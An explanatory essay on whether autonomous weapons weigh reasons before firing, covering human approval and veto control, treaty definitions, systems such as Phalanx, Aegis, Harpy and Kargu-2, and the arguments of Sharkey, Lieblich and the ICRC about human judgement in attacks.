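# Do Autonomous Weapons Deliberate Before They Fire, and How Could Anyone Check?

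## What it means for a weapon to act automatically or to deliberate

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without a person intervening. Some guns that defend ships against missiles can work this way, and so can some drones that circle over an area until they find a vehicle to strike. Soldiers, lawyers and philosophers have argued for well over a decade about whether armies should use such weapons at all. Much of that argument depends on what happens between the weapon detecting a target and firing, and whether any of it amounts to deliberation.

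Suppose an armed drone is flying over a road when its camera picks up a truck. The drone's software compares the image with a target profile, the stored description (a shape, heat pattern, radar signal or class of object) that sensor data must match before the weapon attacks. The truck matches, and two seconds later the drone fires.

That attack is one engagement, meaning one use of force against one target or group of targets. The two seconds are a pause, a word that covers any interval between detection and attack, whatever happens during it. Someone with a stopwatch could measure the pause exactly and still not know which of these things had filled it:

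1. The software went on computing. Perhaps it repeated the same match on fresh camera frames, or perhaps it compared firing now with firing later or not at all.
2. The software sent the picture to an operator and held fire until the operator said yes.
3. The software announced the attack to an operator, and two seconds went by without an objection.
4. The drone was turning to line up its missile, and everything else had already finished.

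The mechanical delay involves no deliberation. An operator, if there was one, may have thought hard, pressed the button out of habit, or been looking at another screen. Further computation is the difficult case because it often involves no thinking, even though "the computer was still working" suggests that it does.

From here on, deliberation means weighing reasons for and against an action, including doubts and missing information, in a way that can change the outcome. An automatic response follows from a rule or trained model as soon as its conditions hold, with no search for reasons against it. Neither definition depends on time, although psychologists do distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, effortful thinking. A machine instructed to wait an hour and then fire is still responding automatically.

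### Approval, veto and neither

The forms of human control differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval control, which military writers often call "in the loop", the weapon fires only if a person approves. Under veto control, or "on the loop", it fires unless a person vetoes it in time. With no human control over the individual engagement, or "out of the loop", nobody is in a position to approve or veto it.

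Both approval and veto come with a decision window, the time a person has to approve or stop an engagement after the system presents it. If the window in the truck case is two seconds and the operator is distracted throughout, the truck is spared under approval control and destroyed under veto control. The two kinds of control differ in who must act, but neither establishes whether the operator weighs the decision. People who work with computer recommendations are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation without looking for evidence against it, and an operator who approves every alert within half a second is responding almost automatically.

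Writers do not use the loop terms consistently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies as "on the loop" a self-aiming rifle that will not operate until a person has selected the target. If the person does nothing, the rifle does not fire, so this is approval control. The entry is better on the boundary between veto control and no control, which it treats as a matter of degree. It gives the example of a sentry gun that engages anything moving within a set area. A commander can switch the gun off, but the entry does not count this as being on the loop, because the gun, once running, selects and engages targets by itself. That answer would seem less obvious if the gun sounded an alarm and waited a full minute before each burst, and no particular number of seconds turns an off switch into a veto. The value of a veto depends on the holder's chance of noticing the coming attack, understanding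 it and reacting in time.

### What "autonomous" leaves out

Governments have argued most over the definition drafted in Geneva by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which met from 2024 to 2026 under a treaty on conventional weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of that December, defines such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can "identify", "select" and "engage" a target without a human operator intervening during those tasks. A note to the draft adds that a system still qualifies if a human operator sets the parameters of the target, so writing the target profile does not count as intervening.

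The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 keeps the three verbs but changes much of the wording around them. The components now need only be "operating together", and the system need only be "capable of" performing the three tasks with deadly effect. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the looser wording matters most for networks. One sensor may capture the data that identifies a candidate target, another node may validate it and a third may carry out the attack, and the division of labour may change with the circumstances. If Sari is right, what happens during the two seconds in such a network is spread across several machines. An investigator who examined only the drone that fired might find a command to fire but no record of how it came to be issued.

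Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair read into the record how the group understood the new wording. According to the United Nations transcript, which was generated by speech-recognition software, the chair stressed that whether a system meets the definition depends on its capability, whatever purpose it was built for. Taken literally, this means that a drone able to run all three steps alone counts as an autonomous weapon even when its crew has set it to ask for approval. The chair also distinguished between personnel choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified, and personnel naming only a category, such as military trucks, and leaving the system to determine which objects within it to attack. In the second case, the system still meets the definition.

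The older American definition is similar. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, a 2012 Department of Defense directive treated a weapon as fully autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Both definitions specify the absence of a person but not what the machine does in the person's place, which is the main reason "automatic" and "autonomous" are so hard to separate. In ordinary speech, an automatic device follows a simple fixed rule, while an autonomous one copes with situations its makers did not spell out. But a gun that fires at every fast object on a certain heading and a drone with a large neural network can both select and engage targets without a person, and no agreed level of sophistication divides them. This question mattered in practice at the Geneva talks, where the inclusion or exclusion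 of existing defensive systems was one of the controversial points, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

Here, "autonomous" describes a weapon that acts without human intervention, and "automatic" describes a response made without any person or machine looking for reasons against it. An autonomous weapon can therefore respond automatically, and whether it could ever do otherwise depends on its software.

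### Reactive and deliberative machines

Robotics engineers distinguish reactive from deliberative control, which helps here up to a point. Under reactive control, a sensor reading leads directly to an action. A robot vacuum cleaner whose bumper touches a chair leg backs up and turns without having any model of the chair. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built mobile robots almost entirely from such links between sensing and action, stacked in layers so that one behaviour could override another.

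A robot under deliberative control first builds a model of its situation. It then predicts the results of several possible actions, scores them and carries out the action with the best score. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, pushed blocks around this way. It was very slow, and its plans worked only while the room matched its model.

Most advanced robots now combine automatic reactions with deliberation. In a common arrangement, a fast control loop keeps the machine stable and clear of obstacles, a planner works over seconds or minutes, and a layer between them turns the plan into a sequence of behaviours. A self-driving car, for example, plans its lane changes but also has an emergency brake that can override the plan.

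A drone can deliberate about some decisions and act automatically on others, so asking whether it deliberates is too coarse. It might compare hundreds of routes for fuel use and exposure to air defences, then strike the first object that matches its target profile without comparing anything. Or its planner might compare five angles of approach to a truck. An engineer could fairly call that deliberative control, but all five options end in an attack. The drone deliberates about whether to attack only if holding fire is one of its options and something it could detect, or fail to detect, would make holding fire rank highest.

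The further computation in the truck case shows how fine the line between acting automatically and deliberating can be. Suppose the software takes ten frames a second and fires after twenty in a row score above 0.9 for "military truck". This takes two seconds, and a low-scoring frame partway through would stop the attack. But the software is still following a rule with one condition, so a red cross on the truck's roof makes no difference unless it lowers the score.

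A better design would keep running odds. If it starts at even odds that the truck is military, and each frame that looks military is 1.5 times as likely to come from a military truck as from a civilian one, the odds multiply by 1.5 with every such frame and pass 99 to 1 at the twelfth. A frame that looks civilian lowers the odds. This is weighing in a fairly literal sense, and it takes account of doubt. But it also assumes that each frame brings new evidence, and twelve pictures of the same misread bus from the same angle are worth little more than one. The evidence also concerns only what the object is, and the step from that answer to the attack is still automatic.

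Designers could arrive at odds of 99 to 1 by weighing the possible results of firing. Let *V* be the value they put on destroying a military truck, *C* the harm they assign to hitting a civilian one, and *p* the probability that this truck is military. Firing has a better expected result than holding fire when *pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*). If *C* is 99 times *V*, the threshold is 0.99. The number in the software may therefore be the result of weighing that people did months earlier in an office, or it may be a default that nobody thought about. The drone behaves identically in both cases. Whether weighing so far removed from the attack is good enough is one of the main disagreements among people who study these weapons.

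Some would require much more for machine deliberation than comparing options. *Warfare* describes a further, hypothetical class of system with something like moral agency, one that debates the merits of its actions or seems to express free will, and adds that no such system exists yet. This description groups deliberation with moral agency, but the two can be separate. Software could compare reasons for holding fire, including reasons its designers had not listed, without having free will or being something we could sensibly blame, though it might compare them badly.

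### The legal duties

This matters in practice because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, including who and what is a lawful target, imposes duties that are hard to meet by matching patterns. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a guardian of that law, lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among the rules that any use of force must satisfy.

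Distinction means telling combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and attacking only the former. Sometimes a target profile helps a great deal, since a warship is recognisable and is always a military objective. But a truck may be a military objective only because of its present use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to exclusively civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout. Human targets pose a similar difficulty, because a combatant who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target.

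Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Sensors can't measure that advantage because it depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day. The attacker must also weigh it against possible deaths, and the two have no common unit.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. One of these duties applies during the pause before firing. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that many but not all states have joined, requires an attacker to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military after all or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

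If a school bus pulls up beside the truck one second into the pause, the truck still matches under the twenty-frame rule, and the drone fires. An operator watching live video might stop the attack, but one looking at a still image taken before the bus arrived would have no reason to. If no operator is watching and the software cannot detect buses, it is unclear to whom the danger could "become apparent." On one reading, the duty does not apply in that case. On a stricter reading, which I find more natural, whoever sent the drone had to ensure that a person or a system would notice the danger, or else keep the drone away from roads that buses use.

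The December draft from the GGE on LAWS places these obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, never on machines, so even a weapon that weighed reasons very well would not relieve its commander of them. It is much less settled when the commander must exercise judgement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) treats context-specific human assessments as a requirement of existing law. Turkey joined the September consensus but said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the report's references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. These positions are compatible on paper, since an assessment made an hour before an attack can still be specific to its context, but they would lead to very different drones.

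For any weapon of this kind, we can therefore ask whether the weighing takes place in a person at each attack, in people before launch, or in the machine. We can also ask what evidence would show someone who was not there that it took place at all.

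## What weapons in service do between detecting a target and firing

Weapons whose workings are public spend most of the time between detection and attack tracking, aiming or waiting for a person. Their software compares measurements with stored conditions. When the measurements meet those conditions, the software either fires or prompts a person for permission. No published account describes software that then checks for further reasons not to fire, but the accounts omit many of the most important settings.

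### Ship defence guns and missiles

Phalanx is a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy's short fact file *MK 15* (2021), the gun can by itself search for a target, evaluate it, track it, fire at it and check whether it has been destroyed.

A search radar measures each contact's range, speed, heading and altitude. The computer then checks whether the contact is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits. If the contact passes these tests, the gun turns towards it and a more precise radar takes over at about eight kilometres. At about two kilometres, the gun either opens fire or recommends firing to an operator, depending on how the crew has set it.

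Most of the pause is the time the missile takes to cross the six kilometres in between. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 20 seconds, and one at three times the speed of sound takes about six. Phalanx uses this time to refine its track of the target until the chance of a hit is highest. This improves its aim but does little to establish whose aircraft is approaching, because Phalanx cannot read the transponder signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves.

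The published tests don't cover who else is in the line of fire, as two accidents show. During an exercise in 1989, the Phalanx on the USS *El Paso* hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell because it still registered as a threat. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the USS *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on the nearby USS *Jarrett*, running in an automatic mode, locked onto the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. Both the drone and the chaff had passed the tests.

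Keeping the gun on standby can also be deadly. When an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS *Stark* in 1987, the ship's Phalanx was in standby mode because the crew expected no attack. The missiles killed 37 sailors.

Who can lift the hold depends on the navy and the mode. RTX, which makes Phalanx, advertises control stations on the current version that let operators see and identify a target before engagement. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, quotes the British government telling Parliament in 2014 that a person must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. It also quotes British military doctrine that describes Phalanx destroying incoming rockets automatically within "very limited parameters". Both statements can be true if "authorise" can mean switching the gun into automatic mode, but then the authorisation may come well before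 any target appears.

Aegis is a larger system that links the radars, computers and missiles on many American and allied warships. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, describes the steps from detection to launch. Before a deployment, the crew gathers information about likely threats in the region and loads a set of if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. When the radar picks up an object, Aegis classifies it by position, course, speed, identity and any reply to a friend-or-foe signal, and by whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. If these indicate a hostile missile, Aegis calculates how to intercept it. It can then choose a weapon and launch with no person involved.

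The US Navy does not normally let the system engage targets without human action. Montgomery describes a deliberate human break before engagement, which crews write into the doctrine statements and back up with a Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. This is approval control, with both a software and a physical part. An old Navy training slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes a similar barrier for ships' weapons generally. At the three readiness levels it covers, nothing can fire until operators change the mode, although at the highest level the system may already be set to track and engage automatically.

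Australian destroyers also carry Aegis. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in an Australian Army journal, their crews can have the system programmed in advance either to fire a missile when a threat meets certain parameters or only to recommend firing. If Aegis is programmed to fire, it does so unless a person watching it intervenes; otherwise, a person must physically act at certain points before the missile can leave the ship.

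None of these accounts gives the length of the pause for a human decision. Watermolen (2025) writes in *The shield of the fleet*, an article from the Navy's engineering centre, that the whole process from detection to engagement takes seconds, with operators selecting the weapon and the computer calculating the timing and the point of interception. Under approval control, the system waits until somebody acts or the incoming missile arrives. Under veto control, the operator can object only while the system prepares to fire, so faster automation leaves less time to object.

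### Munitions that circle until they find a radar

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a small uncrewed aircraft that destroys air defence radars by flying into them. Operators launch it towards an area where they expect radars. It circles there, for hours if necessary, while a receiver picks up radar transmissions and software compares them with a stored set of signals. When a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the transmitter, and nobody has to approve the dive. If nothing matches before the fuel runs out, the flight ends without an attack. The American advocacy group ARI, in an April 2026 paper, lists Harpy-class munitions alongside Phalanx, Aegis and the Patriot air defence system as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger on each shot.

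The hours of circling come before detection, so they are not evidence of restraint. The time between detection and impact starts only when the receiver picks up a matching signal, and most of it is the dive. A match indicates the type of radar, but not whether an ambulance is parked next to it or whether the radar's crew is trying to surrender.

The United States has built search weapons on the same principle. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that their software compares a possible target with a library of approved ones and does not start an attack if the target is missing from the library. He also describes limits on the area such a weapon may search and how long it may search. The library check is only as reliable as the matching, since the software counts a civilian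 object that resembles an entry in the library as a match.

The remaining risk depends heavily on where people send the weapon. Work's safest example is CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when its sonar picked up a hostile submarine. The mine's software ignored surface ships, civilians do not travel in submarines at those depths, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a flying munition designed to search about 62 square miles of land for missile launchers, is at the other end of the range. It passed its tests, but the Department of Defense never fielded it, because its leaders feared that the risk of unintended attacks would grow with the area and length of the search. Nobody expected either weapon to deal with doubtful cases itself. CAPTOR's designers chose a place that had hardly any, and officials decided that LOCAAS would encounter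 too many.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with several rotors and an explosive charge. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers and supply convoys during fighting in Libya the previous year. The panel named the Kargu-2 as one of the lethal autonomous weapons involved and said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

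Ismail Demir, the head of the Turkish government's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could carry the technology (Kallenborn, 2025, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*).

The panel mentions ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons as alternatives in the same sentence, so a reader cannot tell which kind carried out any particular attack. "Remotely engaged" could even suggest an operator. The remark about programming describes what the drones could do without a connection, but it does not show that one of them selected a person and struck without anyone's approval. The panel published no detection time, match score or record of an operator's command for any strike. Kallenborn points out that lethal autonomy is sometimes just a setting on a drone that a person can also fly remotely. The Libyan case is therefore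 good evidence that such a drone was on the battlefield, but weak evidence about what happened in the seconds before it attacked.

### Drones that finish an attack after jamming

Many attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. Jamming often cuts the video near the end of the flight, so both sides have fitted some drones with software that can complete the attack without the pilot.

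In the simplest arrangement, the drone's pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. The software then follows that part of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone takes about 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the link fails during that time, nobody can call off the attack, even if civilians approach the vehicle.

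A drone like this isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person chose the target. Work classifies munitions that home in on a target the operator chose as semi-autonomous, and some have been in use since the Second World War. But suppose the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, and the drone goes on to search for any object that resembles a tank. The software then selects the target as well as following it, though the two attacks could look identical from the ground.

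This makes it hard to say how common fully autonomous attacks are. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn, but few of those had any such software at first. About ten thousand of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024, fewer than one in a hundred, had AI guidance, and orders for add-on guidance kits reached tens of thousands the following year. Those figures cover all drones with the equipment, including those that only follow a target the pilot has marked. Kallenborn notes that a drone with machine vision and a specialised AI chip may have a person approving its attacks, a person supervising them or nobody at all, depending on the code. Counting drones or chips therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of autonomous attackers.

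Public information is most limited on what these drones do when the match is uncertain. Software that has lost its target might keep heading for the last known position, break off the attack, return control to the pilot if the link recovers, or switch to the most similar object nearby. Manufacturers seldom disclose which of these a given drone does, or how poor the match must be before it does so.

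Doubtful matches are probably common. In a collection from the Modern War Institute (2025), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, Jules Hurst writes that trained recognition is reliable only when the conditions of use resemble those of training. He cites an experiment in which image software easily identified vehicles on a road but made startling errors once the vehicles were turned over. Wrecked, camouflaged and half-buried vehicles are common in Ukraine, and a diving drone's view of its target changes rapidly.

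### Rules and trained recognition

Phalanx and the older parts of Aegis run on rules that people wrote. If Phalanx fires at the wrong object and the data survive, an engineer can check each test the object passed, such as whether it was approaching, whether it could have reached the ship, and whether its speed was within the limits. The engineer can then identify the test that let the object through and change it. ARI says the logic of such systems can in principle be read after the event, even when the result was a tragedy.

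Image recognition instead uses a neural network, which engineers train by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers are mostly right. Given a new picture, the network produces a score for each type of object, such as 0.93 for "tank". An investigator might recover the picture, the score and the version of the software, and reproduce the score without learning why the network gave it, because no line in the network corresponds to "it has tracks" or "it has a gun barrel". Some tools help a little by highlighting the parts of a picture that affected the score most. They might show, for instance, that the score depended on the mud around the vehicle.

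The difference matters in practice when conditions change. ARI gives the example of software trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. The software's scores can stay high while its answers become wrong, so a rule such as "hold fire below 0.9" may fail just when holding fire matters most.

The contrast with older software is real but easy to exaggerate, because a decision that can be traced afterwards can still be hard to predict. Montgomery interviewed operators from Aegis ships and found that many did not trust the system to run with only a person supervising. One reason was that they did not understand how the doctrine statements interacted. Another was that coastlines and turbulent air can make a radar register objects that aren't there or miss ones that are, so even a rule that is easy to understand can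 receive a false reading.

Some weapons combine written rules with machine learning. Watermolen reports that machine learning now speeds up radar processing for Aegis by filtering out background noise to pick out possible threats. If a trained filter lets through a flock of birds, the written rules will then treat the flock as a genuine contact. An investigator could trace how the rules were applied, but not why the filter let the birds through.

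Whatever kind of software is used, the last step is usually a simple comparison with a rule or threshold, as in the truck example. Waiting can improve the evidence used in that comparison. Aegis, for example, merges readings from several sensors into a single track, which should make misidentification less likely. But the wait ends when the track is good enough or when a person responds. The published sequences include no further step in which the software evaluates whether a correctly identified target should be attacked.

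Knowing the threshold is also of little use without knowing where the weapon is. Suppose that at a certain threshold, a drone's software flags 95 of every 100 military trucks and wrongly flags 2 of every 100 civilian ones. On a road near the front that carries only military trucks, every truck it flags is a lawful kind of target. On a highway with 50 civilian trucks for each military one, the same software at the same threshold will flag slightly more civilian trucks than military ones. The person who chose the road therefore had more influence on the number of wrongful attacks than the person who set the threshold.

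The same kind of software also helps people draw up target lists. A Pentagon official credited AI with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026). In that case the targets are selected before launch, and the weapon may be an ordinary missile that flies to a set of coordinates.

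### Settings that militaries do not publish

No public source gives the score at which any particular drone in Ukraine will attack, the doctrine statements that an Aegis ship has loaded, or how often crews in combat leave their weapons in automatic modes. The US Navy classifies the rate at which the main Aegis radar reports false contacts or misses real ones. Without that figure, an outsider can't judge whether an operator who accepts every alert is careless or sensibly relying on a good radar.

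Bode and Watts had the same problem with their 28 air defence systems. Many technical capabilities were not public, and manufacturers and governments used "autonomous" to mean different things, sometimes only that a system could operate apart from a larger network. As a rough substitute, the two researchers recorded how quickly each system could respond and how many targets it could track or engage at once, where they could find the figures. These figures suggest how much opportunity a person has to intervene, but not how anyone used it.

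Even in well-studied incidents, it can be unclear whether the weapon needed human approval to fire. An American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Iraq in 2003. According to CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the Patriot needed human approval for each engagement, and the operator accepted its mistaken identification. Montgomery, writing about that year's Patriot accidents as a group, describes batteries that ran automatically while their crews watched and could step in. If that was true of the battery that hit the Tornado, it may have fired without anyone approving the shot.

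## The view that a person must deliberate over each attack

Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person must weigh the reasons for and against each attack shortly before it happens, and that pressing a button does not prove that anyone has done so. They think it hardly matters whether the Patriot crew had to approve the shot at the Tornado or could only have stopped it, since neither arrangement gave anyone much chance to think.

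Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, makes the psychological case in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He wrote it as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. He starts from the distinction between fast, automatic reasoning, which a tennis player uses to return a serve, and slow, deliberative reasoning, which a diplomat uses to consider an offer. Automatic reasoning happens first. People can override it, but stress or a deadline easily interferes with the attention and memory they need to do so.

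Automatic reasoning serves tennis players well. Sharkey thinks it is dangerous for choosing targets because of four habits:

- It suppresses doubt. If something ambiguous looks like a legitimate target, the observer feels certain that it is one.
- It invents causes and intentions. People loading muck rakes onto a truck become people loading rifles.
- It favours whatever somebody has suggested, including a computer, which is how automation bias arises.
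- It ignores missing evidence. A man firing a rifle seems hostile until the observer looks around and sees the wolf that is hunting his goats.

The wolf example is the most useful of these. An operator who sees only the man may be reasoning sensibly from the picture on the screen, but the wolf is outside that picture. Only an operator who wonders what else could explain the gunshot will move the camera.

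### Five levels of control

Sharkey then sorts weapons into five levels according to what is left for a person to do:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey considers this the ideal.
2. Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them. This could be acceptable if the person has the time and attention to examine each one. A ranked list is risky because people tend to take the top entry.
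3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack. Sharkey rejects this because it encourages automation bias.
4. Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack. He rejects this too, because time pressure encourages all four habits. The attack also goes ahead by default, whereas the law presumes in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without a person. He rejects this outright.

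Sharkey rejects approval control, even though it sounds like the safeguard that worried citizens would ask for. He relies on an experiment with an interface for supervising missiles in flight, in which operators who had to approve the computer's recommendations became much less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

Sharkey's boundary between choosing and approving is hard to defend. An operator with live video and ten minutes to approve a single target has more opportunity to deliberate than one with ten seconds to choose from a list of twenty. The psychological evidence supports requiring time, information and attention, however many targets are on the screen. Sharkey's own conditions for meaningful control fit this reading better than his levels of control do. They require that the operator understand the situation around the target, notice changes, think actively about the attack,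 have enough time to do so and be able to call it off quickly. A well-designed approval system might satisfy all of them.

His reason for rejecting the last level is also weak. He calls it unacceptable because the weapon selects and attacks targets autonomously, but whether that is acceptable is the point in dispute. Evidence that people reason badly in a hurry doesn't show how software performs. A better reason, given in *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey 2016), is that nobody yet knew how to build an autonomous weapon that would reliably obey the law, except perhaps in very narrow circumstances. Technical progress could overturn that objection.

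### The duty to consider each case

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti (2016) look for an objection to autonomous weapons that would still hold if the technology improved. Lieblich (2016) presented a short version, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, to governments in Geneva. He thinks the usual debate keeps repeating itself. When critics predict that machines will make mistakes, others reply that future machines will do better. He also thinks that critics who appeal to dignity and due process seldom explain why those ideas apply in war, where soldiers may kill enemies without a hearing.

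The two scholars borrow their answer from administrative law, which governs how officials use public power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state that uses force in a modern war is exercising executive power over individuals.
2. Officials who exercise such power must consider each case on its facts, and must not bind themselves in advance.
3. In war, this duty lasts until the final moment before firing.
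4. An autonomous weapon cannot consider a case, because it follows preset rules and cannot reflect on its own reasoning.

If this is right, whoever launches the weapon has decided every case before seeing it, and the use of force is arbitrary even when the target turns out to be lawful.

The claim about executive power departs from an older view of war as a struggle between whole peoples, in which enemy civilians had to endure the hardships. Lieblich replies that most wars now set a powerful state against an armed group, often in territory without a functioning government, where the attacker may be the only party able to protect the people living there. He adds that a state should not subject foreign civilians to treatment it would never allow for its own. A European directive of 1995 already gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated data processing.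 Lieblich's argument is persuasive for a state whose drones patrol the same villages for months, but less so for the front line in Ukraine, where two states with large armies are fighting each other.

Lieblich tries to extend the duty to enemy soldiers. He argues that soldiers are lawful targets because they are presumed to be a threat, so somebody must check that the particular soldier being targeted still is one. This argument holds for wounded and surrendering soldiers, but the law already protects them. Under the traditional rule, any other soldier may be attacked on the basis of status alone, and Lieblich acknowledges that challenges to this rule may describe what the law should be rather than what it is.

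The rule against binding oneself in advance is justified by respect for the person affected and by the difficulty of foreseeing complicated situations. Lieblich cites a 1971 British case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, but it is less strict than his argument requires. The ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had bought a huge number of gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords let the ministry keep its rule as long as it listened to anyone with something new to say.

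By that standard, a fixed target profile is not arbitrary in itself. The objection would be that the weapon cannot respond to new information, such as a red cross on the truck's roof or a driver waving a white cloth. This objection is narrower than Lieblich's but probably stronger, because it matches the attacker's existing duty to call off an attack when a problem becomes apparent.

If the duty to deliberate lasts until the final moment, bullets and shells seem to breach it, because nobody can recall them once they are fired. Lieblich answers that they land too soon for anything relevant to change. Landmines can stay in place for years, and he suggests that they may be unlawful for the same reason as autonomous weapons. The argument therefore depends on how much could change between the last human judgement and the impact. Among autonomous weapons, it counts much more strongly against a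 munition that circles above a town for six hours than against a missile that searches a patch of empty sea for thirty seconds.

Militaries also use force without choosing individual targets. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives the example of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s. A helicopter crew drops it after a sonar contact, and it then pursues any submarine in range. Infantry fire into areas where they know only roughly where the enemy is. Not every soldier involved in an attack weighs the case for it, either. A gun crew that receives coordinates normally fires at them, and is legally expected to refuse only if the order is plainly unlawful. If these practices are acceptable, the duty to consider each attack must often fall on a commander who does not fire the weapon.

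Supporters of autonomous weapons similarly argue that programmers exercise discretion when they write the software, and commanders when they decide to launch. Lieblich replies that if commanders cannot predict what the weapon will do, they have not really decided on the attacks it makes, and that if they can predict it exactly, the weapon must be too simple to apply the law's complicated standards.

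The second half of the dilemma assumes that a lawful attack always requires a complicated judgement from the weapon. The CAPTOR mine, a simple deep-water device, is a counterexample. Lieblich says such uncluttered surroundings are rare in modern war. If he is right, that is a reason to keep autonomous weapons out of most places, but it does not make their use arbitrary in the rest.

He has a better answer to the proposal that a weapon should freeze whenever a situation is too complex for it, which is that recognising complexity already takes judgement. If software gives a school bus a score of 0.97 for "military truck", that score provides no signal to freeze.

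Lieblich says only that humans must make the final decisions for as long as machines cannot reflect on their own reasoning, so his argument could in principle allow better machines to make those decisions.

### The Red Cross and the campaigners

The ICRC insists on human judgement but does not demand human approval of every strike. Under its position paper of December 2025, people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that task to a machine. They make this judgement when they activate the weapon. The paper treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and strikes something as an attack that began when a person switched the weapon on. By then, the commander must have made sure that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes.

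Nobody could do that for a drone that roams a city for a day looking for trucks. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that keeps the number of possible outcomes small. Autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would limit how long the weapon operates, how far it ranges and how many engagements it carries out. A person would have to be able to supervise and intervene wherever feasible, and a weapon without such supervision would need a reliable way to destroy or disable itself.

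The treaty would also ban weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people. A person's legal status can change within seconds, and a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one getting ready to fire it to a sensor. The ICRC's position on attacks on people is therefore close to Sharkey's, because a person would have to choose the target. The ICRC would accept careful judgement in advance for attacks on radars or warships.

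According to the position paper, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made possible. This argument does not depend on a new treaty. Suppose a unit has two drones, one autonomous and one piloted over a live video link, and either could destroy the truck. If the pilot could have seen the school bus pull up and called off the attack, the law may have required the unit to use the piloted drone.

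In August 2026, the ICRC told delegates at the Geneva talks that their draft text on human judgement and control was a strong basis for a treaty. But it objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. It proposed wording for both rules.

Campaign groups focus more on what machines lack. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013, wants a treaty against weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control", and says that machines reduce the people they target to data points. Human Rights Watch argues that only a person can read another person's intentions. In its example, which Heller discusses at length, children play with realistic toy guns near a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. Human Rights Watch says a human soldier could identify with the mother's fear and the children's game, and so realise that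 nobody is attacking.

"Meaningful human control" could mean a decision about each strike or the kind of limits that the ICRC proposes, and this vagueness is probably one reason so many governments have been willing to use the phrase. The example also leaves open how often a person must decide.

### Different weapons, different control

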